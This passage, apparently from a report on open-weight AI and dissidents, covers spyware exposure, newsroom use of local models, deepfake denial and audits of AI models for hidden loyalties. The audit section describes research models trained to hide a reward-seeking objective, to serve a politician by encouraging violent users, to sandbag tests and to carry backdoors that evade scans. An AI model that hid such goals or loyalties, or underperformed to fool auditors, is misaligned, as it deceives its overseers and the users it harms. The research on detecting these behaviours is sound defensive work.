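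They found that NTV reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. These effects are very large for one channel, and considerably larger than those a similar study found in the United States. This may be because independent news has more influence where people have few other sources of it.

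It still wasn't enough. Putin won the presidency in March 2000, and NTV went on criticising him. In June prosecutors jailed Vladimir Gusinsky, the majority owner of NTV's parent company, Media Most, for three days on suspicion of fraud. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), the acting press minister offered while Gusinsky was in custody to drop the charges if he sold Media Most to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, at a price Gazprom would set. He signed in July, prosecutors closed the case six days later, and he left Russia the same day. Media Most then refused to honour the agreement, saying he had signed under duress. Gazprom took over NTV anyway in 2001, and the channel has supported the government ever since.

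Gusinsky and Ivcher each owned a channel big enough to hurt his country's ruler, who took it away. Channel N survived to show the Kouri tape partly because it had seemed harmless. This is a serious problem for a lone defender, since the large audience she needs to check a ruler also gives the ruler a reason to destroy her, and a ruler with only one such opponent can concentrate on her.

By 2016 Russia's only independent television news channel was TV Rain. The government had forced it off cable two years earlier, cutting its audience from millions to tens of thousands of paying viewers online. In *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy*, Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022) offered a free month's subscription to all internet users in 15 of 42 medium-sized cities, chosen at random, shortly before the 2016 parliamentary election. On average the offer had no significant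 effect on the ruling party's vote. The party's vote rose in districts that already supported it and fell slightly in districts that didn't.

A second experiment gave free access to randomly chosen people in a telephone survey. Those who got their news from social media became more set in their existing views, while those who relied on traditional media turned against the ruling party. The paper suggests this may be why autocrats tolerate a few independent outlets online, since they can learn from them what is going on without losing much support. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian government shut down TV Rain and nearly all the other independent media.

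### What an open model would have added

An AI model would probably have helped very little in September 2000. The Kouri tape was 56 minutes long and the sound was poor, so a model might have cleaned up the audio and produced a transcript. But anyone could see the money change hands, and La República printed a transcript the next day. A model on a journalist's laptop would have done none of the hard parts, which were getting hold of the tape, finding a channel that would show it and making the other channels follow.

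AI could have helped more before and after the broadcast. Congress ended up with more than 1,600 of Montesinos's tapes and had made only a fraction of them public by 2004. Today's models could transcribe and index the whole collection in days. With their help, an agency as small as Valenzuela's might have traced payments and shell companies, work that would otherwise have taken a large newsroom. In Besley and Prat's model, cheaper investigation makes it more likely that too many outlets will find the same proof for the ruler to afford to silence them all.

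Cheaper journalism also allows more outlets to exist. If starting one costs *c* and the chance of a scandal is *q*, an uncaptured market can support about *qa*/*c* of them. With *a* = 10 and *q* = 0.5, a cost of 1 allows five outlets, which is below the limit of ten, so the ruler buys them. If AI cut the cost to 0.25, the market could support twenty, and the ruler would give up trying to buy them. But this assumes that all voters watch every new outlet, and twenty websites with a thousand readers each would have worried Montesinos even less than Channel N did.

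AI would have helped Montesinos too. His staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock so he could measure how many minutes each channel gave each politician, and he met the station owners every day to plan the evening news. A model could do most of that work for almost nothing, whether or not its weights were open.

AI might also have protected Montesinos from the kind of leak that brought him down. More than 1,400 people were in his network, and any of them might have talked. If AI had done the work of his clerks and technicians, he would still have had to bribe the channels, but far fewer people could have leaked a tape.

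## Investigators of state spyware, and what an open model adds to their work

Spyware is software that an attacker secretly installs on a phone to read messages, track the owner and switch on the microphone. Most victims never notice it, and it leaves much less visible evidence than the bribe recorded on the Kouri tape. To expose it, somebody has to get a working copy, analyze it and trace it to a seller or a buyer. In August 2016 the Citizen Lab, a small laboratory at the University of Toronto, did this in about two weeks, starting from two text messages.

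### Two text messages and an old iPhone

Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received messages with a link that promised "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons. He had reason to be suspicious. According to Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016), he had spent eight months in jail in 2011 for supporting a petition for democracy, and had since lost his passport, his car and $140,000 from his bank account. Attackers had already targeted him with spyware from two other companies. Instead of opening the link, he forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab.

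The researchers recognised the web address from a network of sites they had mapped while studying an earlier hacking group based in the UAE. They had attributed the network to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells its Pegasus spyware only to governments. They had found links to these sites before, but none worked, perhaps because operators switch a link off after one click so that nobody can study it. Mansoor hadn't clicked, and his link was still live. The researchers factory-reset an iPhone 5 and typed in the address from his screenshots. A blank page opened, the browser closed after about ten seconds, and unknown software installed itself on the phone.

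The link had set off a chain of three exploits, pieces of code that each use a flaw in other software. The first ran the attacker's code in the browser, the second located the core of the operating system in memory, and the third took control of it. All three flaws were zero-days, meaning that Apple didn't know about them. A broker had paid $1 million for a similar chain the year before. Lookout, a security company, confirmed the analysis. The two teams told Apple, which released a fix as the lab published its report. Deibert, the lab's director, suggested in *Disarming a Cyber Mercenary, Patching Apple Zero Days* that the hundreds of millions of iPhone owners should pause to thank Mansoor.

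This case is about as close as exposure gets to a best-shot good, because one laboratory obtained the proof and a second team made it more convincing. But the lab had prepared for years. A group starting from nothing that August would have had a strange link and no idea whose it was. The evidence about the buyer was also indirect. The lab named the UAE government as the likely operator because the exploits were very expensive, NSO sold only to governments, and the UAE had targeted Mansoor before.

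The exposure Mansoor made possible led to safer iPhones for owners all over the world, but it did not protect him. The Emirati authorities have held him since 20 March 2017, less than seven months after the report. PEN International's *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor*, a campaign page from November 2026, gives his prison terms as 25 years in total, on vaguely worded national security charges. He has reportedly been held in an isolation ward, in a cell with no bed, drinking water or shower. PEN regards his imprisonment as retaliation for his human rights work in general, and there is no direct evidence that the spyware report caused it.

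### What took companies, courts and governments

Apple's fix closed three security flaws, but NSO kept selling Pegasus. The next large exposure, the Pegasus Project, needed far more people. News organisations published it in July 2021, based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers of potential targets. According to Amnesty International's *The Pegasus Project*, more than 80 journalists from 17 media organisations in 10 countries took part. Forbidden Stories, a non-profit in Paris, coordinated them, and Amnesty's Security Lab examined the phones.

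A phone number on a list doesn't prove that anyone hacked the phone. Reporters had to identify the number's owner, find them and persuade them to hand over a device that held their private life. Amnesty's technicians then looked for traces of Pegasus, and the Citizen Lab reviewed their work. Transcend's *About the Pegasus Project* reports an infection or attempted infection in 85% of cases, or 37 phones in total. Forbidden Stories' *Pegasus the new global weapon for silencing journalists* counted nearly 200 journalists among the people NSO's clients had selected.

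One infected phone is enough to prove that Pegasus works and that somebody is using it on activists. Establishing the scale of the abuse was more of a total-effort good, since every phone and every country added new evidence. Amnesty also found traces of zero-click attacks, which infect a phone without the owner tapping anything. Mansoor's caution would not have protected him from those, and he would have had no message to forward.

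Amazon's cloud business then shut down accounts linked to NSO, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group spyware sold to governments used to target activists, politicians, journalists*. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying it with technology without a licence. The listing did not forbid other governments from buying from NSO.

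WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had already sued NSO in 2019 after attackers used a flaw in the app to send spyware to about 1,400 users. According to SecurityWeek, a judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (Chapman, 2025) reports that she did not find NSO's conduct "particularly egregious" enough to justify the jury's sum. On the same day she permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, which may matter more than the damages because NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business.

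*WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users* (Bell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta accused NSO of still targeting WhatsApp users and asked Judge Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. Its evidence was a statement by one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. Meta would not explain in detail how he had found them, because NSO could use the explanation to hide better. Hamilton denied the request on 16 October. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes her as saying that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because of a similar fear of revealing security information.

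Detailed evidence makes a report on spyware more convincing, but it also shows the spyware maker what to change. The Citizen Lab held back samples of the attack on Mansoor to protect ongoing investigations.

Ten years after those text messages, NSO has lost in court, faces American trade restrictions and, if Meta is right, is still attacking people. One laboratory could expose it, and Apple could make one set of attacks useless within weeks. The trade restrictions required a government, and the injunction required a company that could afford six years of litigation. None of this checked the UAE's rulers, who stayed in power and kept Mansoor in jail.

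AI was not decisive in any of this either. The hard parts in 2016 were getting a live link and knowing whose it was, and a language model on the lab's computers would have provided neither. A model might have sped up the next step, working out what the captured code did, or let a less expert group attempt it. A model looks more useful for investigating zero-click attacks, because the evidence may be a few odd entries in a phone's logs that someone has to find. Phone logs and backups can reveal everyone the owner talks to, which is a strong reason to keep them off an AI company's servers. But a model can search only the phones that people hand over, and the Pegasus Project knew whom to ask because someone had leaked a list.

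### Reporters who run their own models

Newsrooms have started running models themselves for much the same reason. For an investigation into the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, ProPublica and the Texas Tribune obtained hundreds of hours of unlabelled audio and video, some of it very graphic. ProPublica's *Using AI responsibly for reporting* describes how the reporters used open-source AI on their own systems to transcribe and sort the recordings, so they could match related files and reconstruct the day. By May 2026 Dataharvest (2026), a European conference for investigative journalists, was offering a beginners' workshop on running models on one's own computer to protect sensitive material and save money.

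Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, has published unusually frank accounts of two such projects. In the first, reporters wanted to know whether Norwegian courts treat rich and poor defendants alike. They collected 9,019 verdicts and needed to extract the circumstances that had made each sentence harsher or milder. Judges describe these in their own words, so a text search wasn't enough.

The reporters used GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI, through Microsoft's cloud. In *Ulikhet for loven* ("Inequality before the law"), Bjørke, Fange and colleagues (2025) admit they hesitated to send an American company sensitive information about Norwegian citizens. A contract that forbade Microsoft to store the data or train on it reassured them only partly, so they removed names and dates and sent only the relevant paragraphs. They compared the model's answers with a hand check of 100 verdicts and found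 the results good enough, though not perfect. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative group that worked with NRK on the statistics, warns that GPT-4 may still have misclassified or invented some circumstances.

Filtering out rare crimes and circumstances left 5,224 cases. Defendants who earned more than 700,000 kroner a year got prison sentences 46% shorter, on average, than those who earned less than 200,000. An apparent bias against defendants with a foreign background was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for other differences between the cases.

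Both published methods name GPT-4, so this project is an example of careful use of a closed model, although Bøe and Bjørke (2026), two of the NRK reporters, later presented it at Dataharvest as an example of local AI. It shows that a closed model can be good enough when reporters can strip out the sensitive parts of their material. Doing that would be much harder with a source's letters or the contents of a dissident's phone.

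NRK had to use an open model for the second project. After health workers warned that choking had become common among young people, the reporters wanted to measure how often popular pornographic videos show it. They gathered 600 of the most-watched videos from 2014 and 600 from 2024. Bøe, Nipen and colleagues (2026) report in *KI ser på porno* ("AI watches porn") that when they tried the closed models, Google's Gemini blocked every request, even with all the adjustable filters off. Microsoft's service accepted the images but seems to have blurred the faces before passing the images to its model, which then often misjudged whether a hand was on a neck.

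Open models had problems too. A small version of Meta's Llama on a reporter's laptop confused body parts, and a larger one sometimes refused or described rough scenes as romantic. Finally the team rented a powerful machine and ran a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, a Chinese open model. Reporters checked every image it flagged and found choking in 10% of the 2014 videos and 25% of those from 2024.

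A closed model's refusals can hinder people who investigate tyranny. Someone who documents torture or the killing of civilians will have footage that is likely to trigger the model's filters. With an open model, the investigator decides what material it may examine. *Running open LLM models* (2025), from the British civic technology charity mySociety, adds that users can later move an open model to different machines. A small group under pressure may have to do that at short notice.

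NRK was worried about the model's Chinese origin, so its reporters ran it on rented machines in Finland and Iceland, and controlled it from an old laptop that they never connected to the company's network. This setup kept their data away from Chinese servers, but it could not show whether somebody had trained the model to answer certain questions falsely. That risk hardly mattered for these videos, but it might matter a great deal for documents about the Chinese government.

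### How many mistakes the models make

Before the full run, NRK tested its chosen model on 60 videos that the reporters had watched themselves. The model caught 11 of the 12 that showed choking and raised a false alarm on 11 of the other 48. Half of its alarms were wrong, which was tolerable because checking a few still images takes seconds.

These error rates would be less tolerable in a search for something rare. Suppose a leak contains 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 matter, and a model makes mistakes at the same rates. It would find about 917 of the 1,000 and also flag about 22,700 documents that don't matter. A reporter would have to read all 23,600 flagged documents, which is about a quarter of the leak and would still take one person months. She would also never see the 83 that the model missed. The real rates could be quite different, since twelve videos is a very small sample.

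Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested something closer to an ordinary investigation. They gave three small open models 292 legal filings, permits, letters and building plans about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, and asked them to find possible stories. The models summarised the collection and planned five to seven lines of inquiry. They searched the documents for each line separately, wrote a report on each with a reference for every claim, and merged the reports. Everything ran on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, and a typical run took two to three hours.

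One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, ran out of memory on the golf course papers. For the other two models, the papers supported 98% of Qwen 3 14B's claims and all of GPT-OSS 20B's. But GPT-OSS did badly on a second collection, 64 articles and reports about AI's effect on the environment. It kept adding facts and documents that apparently came from its training, not from the search. Its error score, which counts invented claims and gives serious ones more weight, rose from 1.5 per report to 22.5. A model may therefore be safer to use on obscure papers than on a famous subject, which is encouraging for people who work with leaks.

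Two other faults would worry an investigator more. When Qwen merged its reports on the golf course, it added two severe errors that were in none of them. The models also concentrated on the collection's main themes, planning and building permits, and neglected unusual documents, which in a leak may be what the investigator needs to find.

Newer models are much better than these, so the rates above are probably too pessimistic for late 2026. But some of the limits don't depend on the model's quality. *AI applications in investigative journalism*, from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, points out that AI can't produce or verify information that nobody has digitized, and that reporters still have to win over sources and obtain what officials hide. Sometimes a simpler tool is also better. *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, a webinar summary from the Global Investigative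 Journalism Network, describes a newsroom that gave up on generative AI for reading disclosure forms and went back to an ordinary program for extracting tables from PDFs.

### What a strong open model needs

Memory usually limits which models a person can run. A model with *P* billion parameters, stored at *b* bits each, needs about *P* × *b*/8 gigabytes. Developers often train models at 16 bits per parameter and users compress them to 4, which cuts the memory to a quarter and makes the model slightly worse. The table uses 4 bits and leaves out the extra memory a model needs while running.

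| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 14 billion | 7 GB | A laptop with 24 GB |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 72 billion | 36 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | A desktop with 512 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |

In 2025 Apple sold a desktop with 512 GB of memory for about $9,500. A small newsroom could afford one, although a model of DeepSeek's size runs slowly on it. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips cost several hundred thousand dollars, but each chip rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour. Renting all eight for forty hours would cost between $640 and $1,280, which even a freelancer might be able to afford for an important story.

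Renting a server brings back part of the privacy problem, because the documents are then on someone else's machine and a court or spy agency can put pressure on its owner. An investigator can choose a provider in a country she trusts, as NRK did. If the material must stay on her premises, she can use only the models that her own hardware can run.

This adds to the delay between closed and open models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The more recent *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months. Most of these open models need a server. For models that can run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the delay was six to twelve months. So a reporter who works entirely offline may be up to a year behind, while a rich government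 can run the best open models, rent the best closed ones or train its own.

A year's delay probably matters little for transcribing interviews or indexing court records, but it matters more for analysing spyware, because the attacker may have used a newer model to find a flaw that the defender's model can't recognise.

### When the ruler has more computers

In a 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, considered what would happen if individuals could use AI to cause entirely new kinds of harm. He argued that large institutions would hold them back, because if everybody has models of a similar generation, governments and companies with more computing power can check bad actors with less. He pointed to Meta's social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch abusers who use smaller ones. The argument sounds much less reassuring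 when the people being held back are dissidents rather than terrorists.

If this is right, there is less to fear from a lone malicious user of an open model. But the same reasoning applies to a lone dissident. Mansoor had far less computing power than the government that was trying to read his messages. If the side with more computing power generally wins, open weights would not protect someone like him from the state. Anyone who uses Zuckerberg's argument and also promises protection from tyranny has to explain why a dissident's contest with the state is different.

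Zuckerberg has since become more guarded. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In July 2026 Meta signed an open letter whose claim is narrower than his original one and covers only defence against cyberattacks.

The difference has a reasonable explanation, but it covers only how spyware gets exposed. The Citizen Lab needed one live link, not more computing power than the attacker, because spyware has to stay hidden from every target and a single careful target can give it away. A chain of exploits worth about $1 million lost most of its value once researchers had opened the link on an old iPhone. With a hundred times as many computers, the attacker could have sent more messages or written more tempting ones, but each message would have been another chance for somebody to forward it to a laboratory.

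A state's advantage in computing power helps it much more to find a defender who has evidence of its spyware than to refute that evidence once it is published. The state can use a model to search millions of private messages for anyone who has contacted a foreign laboratory, then arrest that person before anyone publishes. An open model might help the defender hide, for instance by rewriting her messages to disguise her style, but a single mistake could still expose her.

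A lone defender can also prompt larger institutions to act. Apple, Amazon, Meta and the US Commerce Department are the sort of well-equipped institutions Zuckerberg had in mind, and they did check NSO to some extent after much smaller groups told them what it was doing. They had their own reasons to act, since NSO was attacking Apple's phones and Meta's users. No comparably powerful institution had as strong a reason to get Mansoor out of prison.

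### When the ruler calls the proof a fake

Besley and Prat assume that nobody can fabricate news. That assumption is much harder to defend now that a ruler who appears on a real tape can call it a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend, because liars gain more from such claims as fakes become more common.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories false in *The Liar's Dividend* (*American Political Science Review*, 2024). In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of real scandals involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another urged supporters to rally against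 the politician's opponents. Both raised support for the politician, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing.

They worked against written reports, however, and mostly failed when participants had seen a video. This suggests that another video like the Kouri tape would be hard to dismiss, but the finding may be out of date. The experiments predate cheap, convincing AI video, and people who have seen hundreds of fakes may be readier to doubt a real recording. Two earlier experiments suggest this. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think any video was fake, including real ones, but no better at spotting deepfakes.

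Politicians already use AI as an excuse to dismiss recordings. In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said two leaked audio clips were AI fakes. The news site Rest of World gave them to independent experts, who judged the second clip authentic but couldn't determine whether the first was. A politician can deny a recording in one sentence, but testing it requires specialists and may be inconclusive.

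Evidence of spyware seems especially vulnerable to denial, because most readers see only a written report that somebody found traces on a phone. NSO disputed the findings of the Pegasus Project and promised to investigate credible claims. But the lab's report on Mansoor also persuaded Apple, which could test the exploits on its own phones and had no wish to embarrass itself. Apple would hardly have issued an urgent fix for flaws that didn't exist, so even readers who couldn't follow the analysis could see that the company believed it.

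So a defender with hard technical proof may need to convince only a few people who can check it for themselves and won't be swayed by a ruler's talk of deepfakes. To convince the wider public, she probably needs a second laboratory or a company to vouch for her. Exposure is then no longer a pure best shot, because the second contribution is much more valuable than it was when people generally believed what they saw. A dissident alone with an open model would lack the reputation and partners that the Citizen Lab had, and the model's output would be worth very little as confirmation.

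Using AI in an investigation also gives the ruler a new way to dismiss it, by claiming that the AI made the story up. NRK was well prepared to answer that claim about its study of the courts, because its reporters had checked a sample by hand and sent the full method to five outside experts in law and statistics before publication. Lighthouse Reports also put the code online. Afterwards, Norway's courts administration asked for money to digitise its verdicts so that judges could compare their sentences. But in the UAE, where there has been evidence of the state's use of spyware since 2016, Mansoor is still in prison.

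## Finding a hidden loyalty inside an AI model

The spyware Pegasus has to infect phones one at a time, but a secret loyalty in a popular AI model would reach everyone who uses the model. If an army used the model, the loyalty could help someone carry out a coup. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls whoever the loyalty serves the "principal", which could be a company executive, a corporation or a state.

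Finding a hidden loyalty looks like the purest example of a best-shot defence. All unmodified copies of a published model have the same weights, so an auditor who proves that one copy is disloyal has proved that they all are. Responding is also easier than it was in Peru, where nobody wanted to march alone. Someone who reads a convincing report can switch to another model the same day, whatever everyone else does, though an army that had built its robots around the model would need much longer.

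### The half-second delay

Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began working on it. Accounts that were probably fake pressured its volunteer maintainer until he gave Jia Tan the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, hidden code that would let the holder of a secret key take control of a computer remotely. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was, though some security researchers suspect a government.

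Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor the following month after noticing that remote logins to a test version of Linux were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. He first thought that somebody had tampered only with the copy of XZ in Debian, a version of Linux, but then traced the backdoor to XZ itself. He stressed that he was not a security researcher. Within hours of his report on 29 March, Linux distributors were going back to older versions of XZ.

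The backdoor had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux, which few companies run on important machines. If nobody had noticed it for another year, its makers might have been able to get into hundreds of millions of computers. Freund was lucky that one step in the hidden code was slow, because a better programmer might have left him no delay to investigate. Although Freund found the problem himself, one colleague helped by isolating the malicious code and another by writing a script to check whether a computer was affected.

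AI played no part in this discovery. A current model could probably compare every new release of a program with its public source code, which would make such discoveries depend less on luck. Auditing an AI model is harder. Other engineers could read the malicious code Freund found and work out what it did, but they can't learn whom a model serves by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights.

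### Three teams out of four

In 2025 a group led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that grades it in training, even where that differs from doing the job well, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated without knowing the secret found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, could reveal it.

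If only one team has to succeed, three successes out of four is very good. But the test covered only one model, its secret was not a loyalty to anyone, and the teams knew they were auditing it, whereas Freund had no reason to expect a backdoor.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have built AI agents to do the auditing. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one agent found the hidden goal in the same model 42% of the time.

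*AuditBench* is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit it. One of the behaviours is a secret loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, a small Claude model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58% with the best extra tool, which makes the model continue scraps of text outside the chat format. A stronger auditor than this 2025 model would probably do better.

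The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviours into the models. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the results of methods that look inside a model also depend on how the behaviour was trained in. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an auditor would find a real loyalty, which would be put there by someone who wanted the audit to fail.

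### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger made the first test models built to study secret loyalties. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, to serve a particular politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help the politician. They did this in about 70% of such conversations, but in at most 1% of conversations where the user's views favoured a different politician.

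The auditors tried five ways of questioning the models. When they did not know which politician the models served, they detected nothing, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. Petri, an automated auditing program, could not tell the models from ordinary ones either. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best method got a revealing reply 17% of the time, and many combinations of model and method still produced none.

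Even a 17% rate of revealing answers could be useful, because an auditor can keep asking. If replies were independent, the chance of at least one revealing answer in twenty would be about 98% (1 − 0.83^20). But Lamerton and Roger knew what they had hidden, so they could discard false alarms by hand more confidently than a real auditor could.

An auditor who has a good guess about whom a model secretly serves has a large advantage, as the Citizen Lab did when it recognised the address in Mansoor's messages. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders can exploit the fact that a disloyal model must be serving somebody. The list of people who could corrupt a major model is probably short, and might start with the developer's chief executive and the head of its government. The list of situations in which the model might help them is much longer. Testing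 the model for loyalty to each of 50 people in 100 situations, with 20 conversations each, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search too expensive, but volunteers with copies of the model could divide it up, and only one of them would have to find the right combination of person and situation.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read samples from three sets of training data and rated 7, 5 and 3 examples, respectively, at its highest level of concern. The researchers had planted 5, 3 and 1 of those. Finding one planted example could be enough to start an investigation. But most developers who publish a model's weights don't publish its training data, so an outside auditor usually can't make this check.

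### What an auditor can do with the weights

Outsiders may be able to detect some loyalties just by using a model, without access to its weights. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended.

Auditors may still need a model's weights, even though the best tools in *AuditBench* did not look inside the model. Those tools need control over the exact text that goes into the model, which the owner of a closed model can refuse. Looking inside also made a great difference in particular cases. One group of models was secretly hostile to AI regulation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in 14 of 16 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words.

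Another method uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) scores them on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% means the probe always rates a lie as more suspicious than a true statement. When test models falsely denied having a hidden goal, the probes scored between 90% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, but only 63% on one. For politically motivated falsehoods, they scored at least 98% on every model except the smallest. A newsroom worried about what a Chinese model will say about the Chinese government could use a test like that, if it asks the right questions.

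If somebody has altered a published model, an auditor can also compare it with the original. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (*Distill to Detect*, 2026) trained a small add-on that makes the original imitate the suspect model. The add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it tends to pick up the most consistent one and exaggerate it. This raised an automated auditor's success rate from 37% to 70% for a hidden preference for owls, and from 33% to 100% for one for Fanta. But the method needs a clean original, so it can't find a loyalty that the developer built in before publishing anything.

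Tests can also stop working once an attacker knows about them. A scan described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identified part of the secret trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the models. When the attacker adapted to the scan, it failed on all 16 backdoors tested. WhatsApp faced the same problem when it refused to explain in court how it had spotted NSO's accounts.

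Someone who publishes a disloyal model can't change the copies that others have downloaded. Anyone who downloads it in 2026 can examine the same weights with the methods of 2028, so the loyalty has to stay hidden even from tests that nobody has invented yet. The owner of a closed model can replace it overnight and leave outsiders nothing to examine. Being able to test the same weights again later is probably the best argument for open weights in this area, although a test developed two years later may come too late to help against a coup.

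### Missed loyalties and false alarms

An audit that misses a loyalty gives the same result as an audit of a clean model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one audit that finds nothing, there is still a 4.5% chance (0.042/0.942) that the model has one. Further audits lower that chance only if they could catch a loyalty that the first one missed.

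If each attempt by the chat-only auditor in *AuditBench* had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten attempts would almost always produce at least one success. But the auditor found some behaviours nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating the same audit helps least with the behaviours it is most likely to miss. A few auditors with different methods are more useful than many who all run the same program. In 64 attempts each, the auditor using chat alone found a hidden concern for animals 60 times and a habit of deferring to users 17 times. When it could also read summaries of Petri's conversations, it found them 37 and 41 times.

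Auditors also accuse innocent models. The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately doing badly on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 160 hours of work, the auditors had judged only one model correctly and had accused all three innocent ones. When they could also retrain the models, they judged two correctly.

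False alarms matter more when there are many models to check. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, have the word "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (2026), ask how a user could tell whether that person also added a backdoor. Suppose nine of the 9,000 had a secret loyalty, and an auditor caught 58% of those but wrongly accused 5% of the rest. The auditor would flag about five disloyal models and 450 innocent ones. Auditing each model repeatedly and flagging it if any audit found something would produce even more false alarms, since even a clean model will eventually fail an audit by chance.

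One auditor's warning therefore needs confirmation, which open weights make much easier. A dissident who found traces of spyware on her phone would need a respected laboratory to vouch for her. If she found a hidden loyalty in an open model, she could publish her questions and settings, and strangers with the same weights could repeat the test without trusting her. If the model were closed, its owner could call her screenshots fake or remove the loyalty before anyone checked. Repeating a test also takes much less effort than devising it, so one person can still supply most of the effort.

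A repeated test proves what a model does, but not who made it do so or why. A developer could blame an accident in training, as xAI in effect did with Grok 4. To show that somebody intended the behavior, an investigator would probably need internal documents or a witness. A prosecutor would have to prove who was responsible and why to convict anyone, though users can abandon the model without knowing either.

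An open model can also do the auditing, which matters if the owners of closed models might refuse to do it or be suspects themselves. But the auditing model could have a hidden loyalty too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test.

### Models that outsiders never see

None of these methods works on a model that the auditor can't access. Amodei worries most about a model that an authoritarian government trains in secret, and its loyalty to the government might not even be hidden from the officials who use it. A government could also take a published model that many auditors had cleared, retrain it, and run the new version on its own servers. The earlier audits would then be no evidence that the new version is free of hidden loyalties.

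Auditing published models mainly protects the people who choose which ones to use. It can help a newsroom or a dissident avoid a model with a hidden loyalty to their enemies, and it makes spreading such a loyalty through a popular open model riskier for a plotter. An outside auditor might be able to prove on her own what a ruler's private system does, but only after someone inside had taken the greater risk of leaking its weights.

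## A small network of hackers against the government of Belarus

Dissidents who can't find an insider to leak a government's secrets can try to break into its computers. The Cyber Partisans, an anonymous group of Belarusian computer specialists, have done this since September 2020. A month earlier, Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, had claimed a landslide victory in an election that the United States and other countries called fraudulent. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the police detained tens of thousands and beat many.

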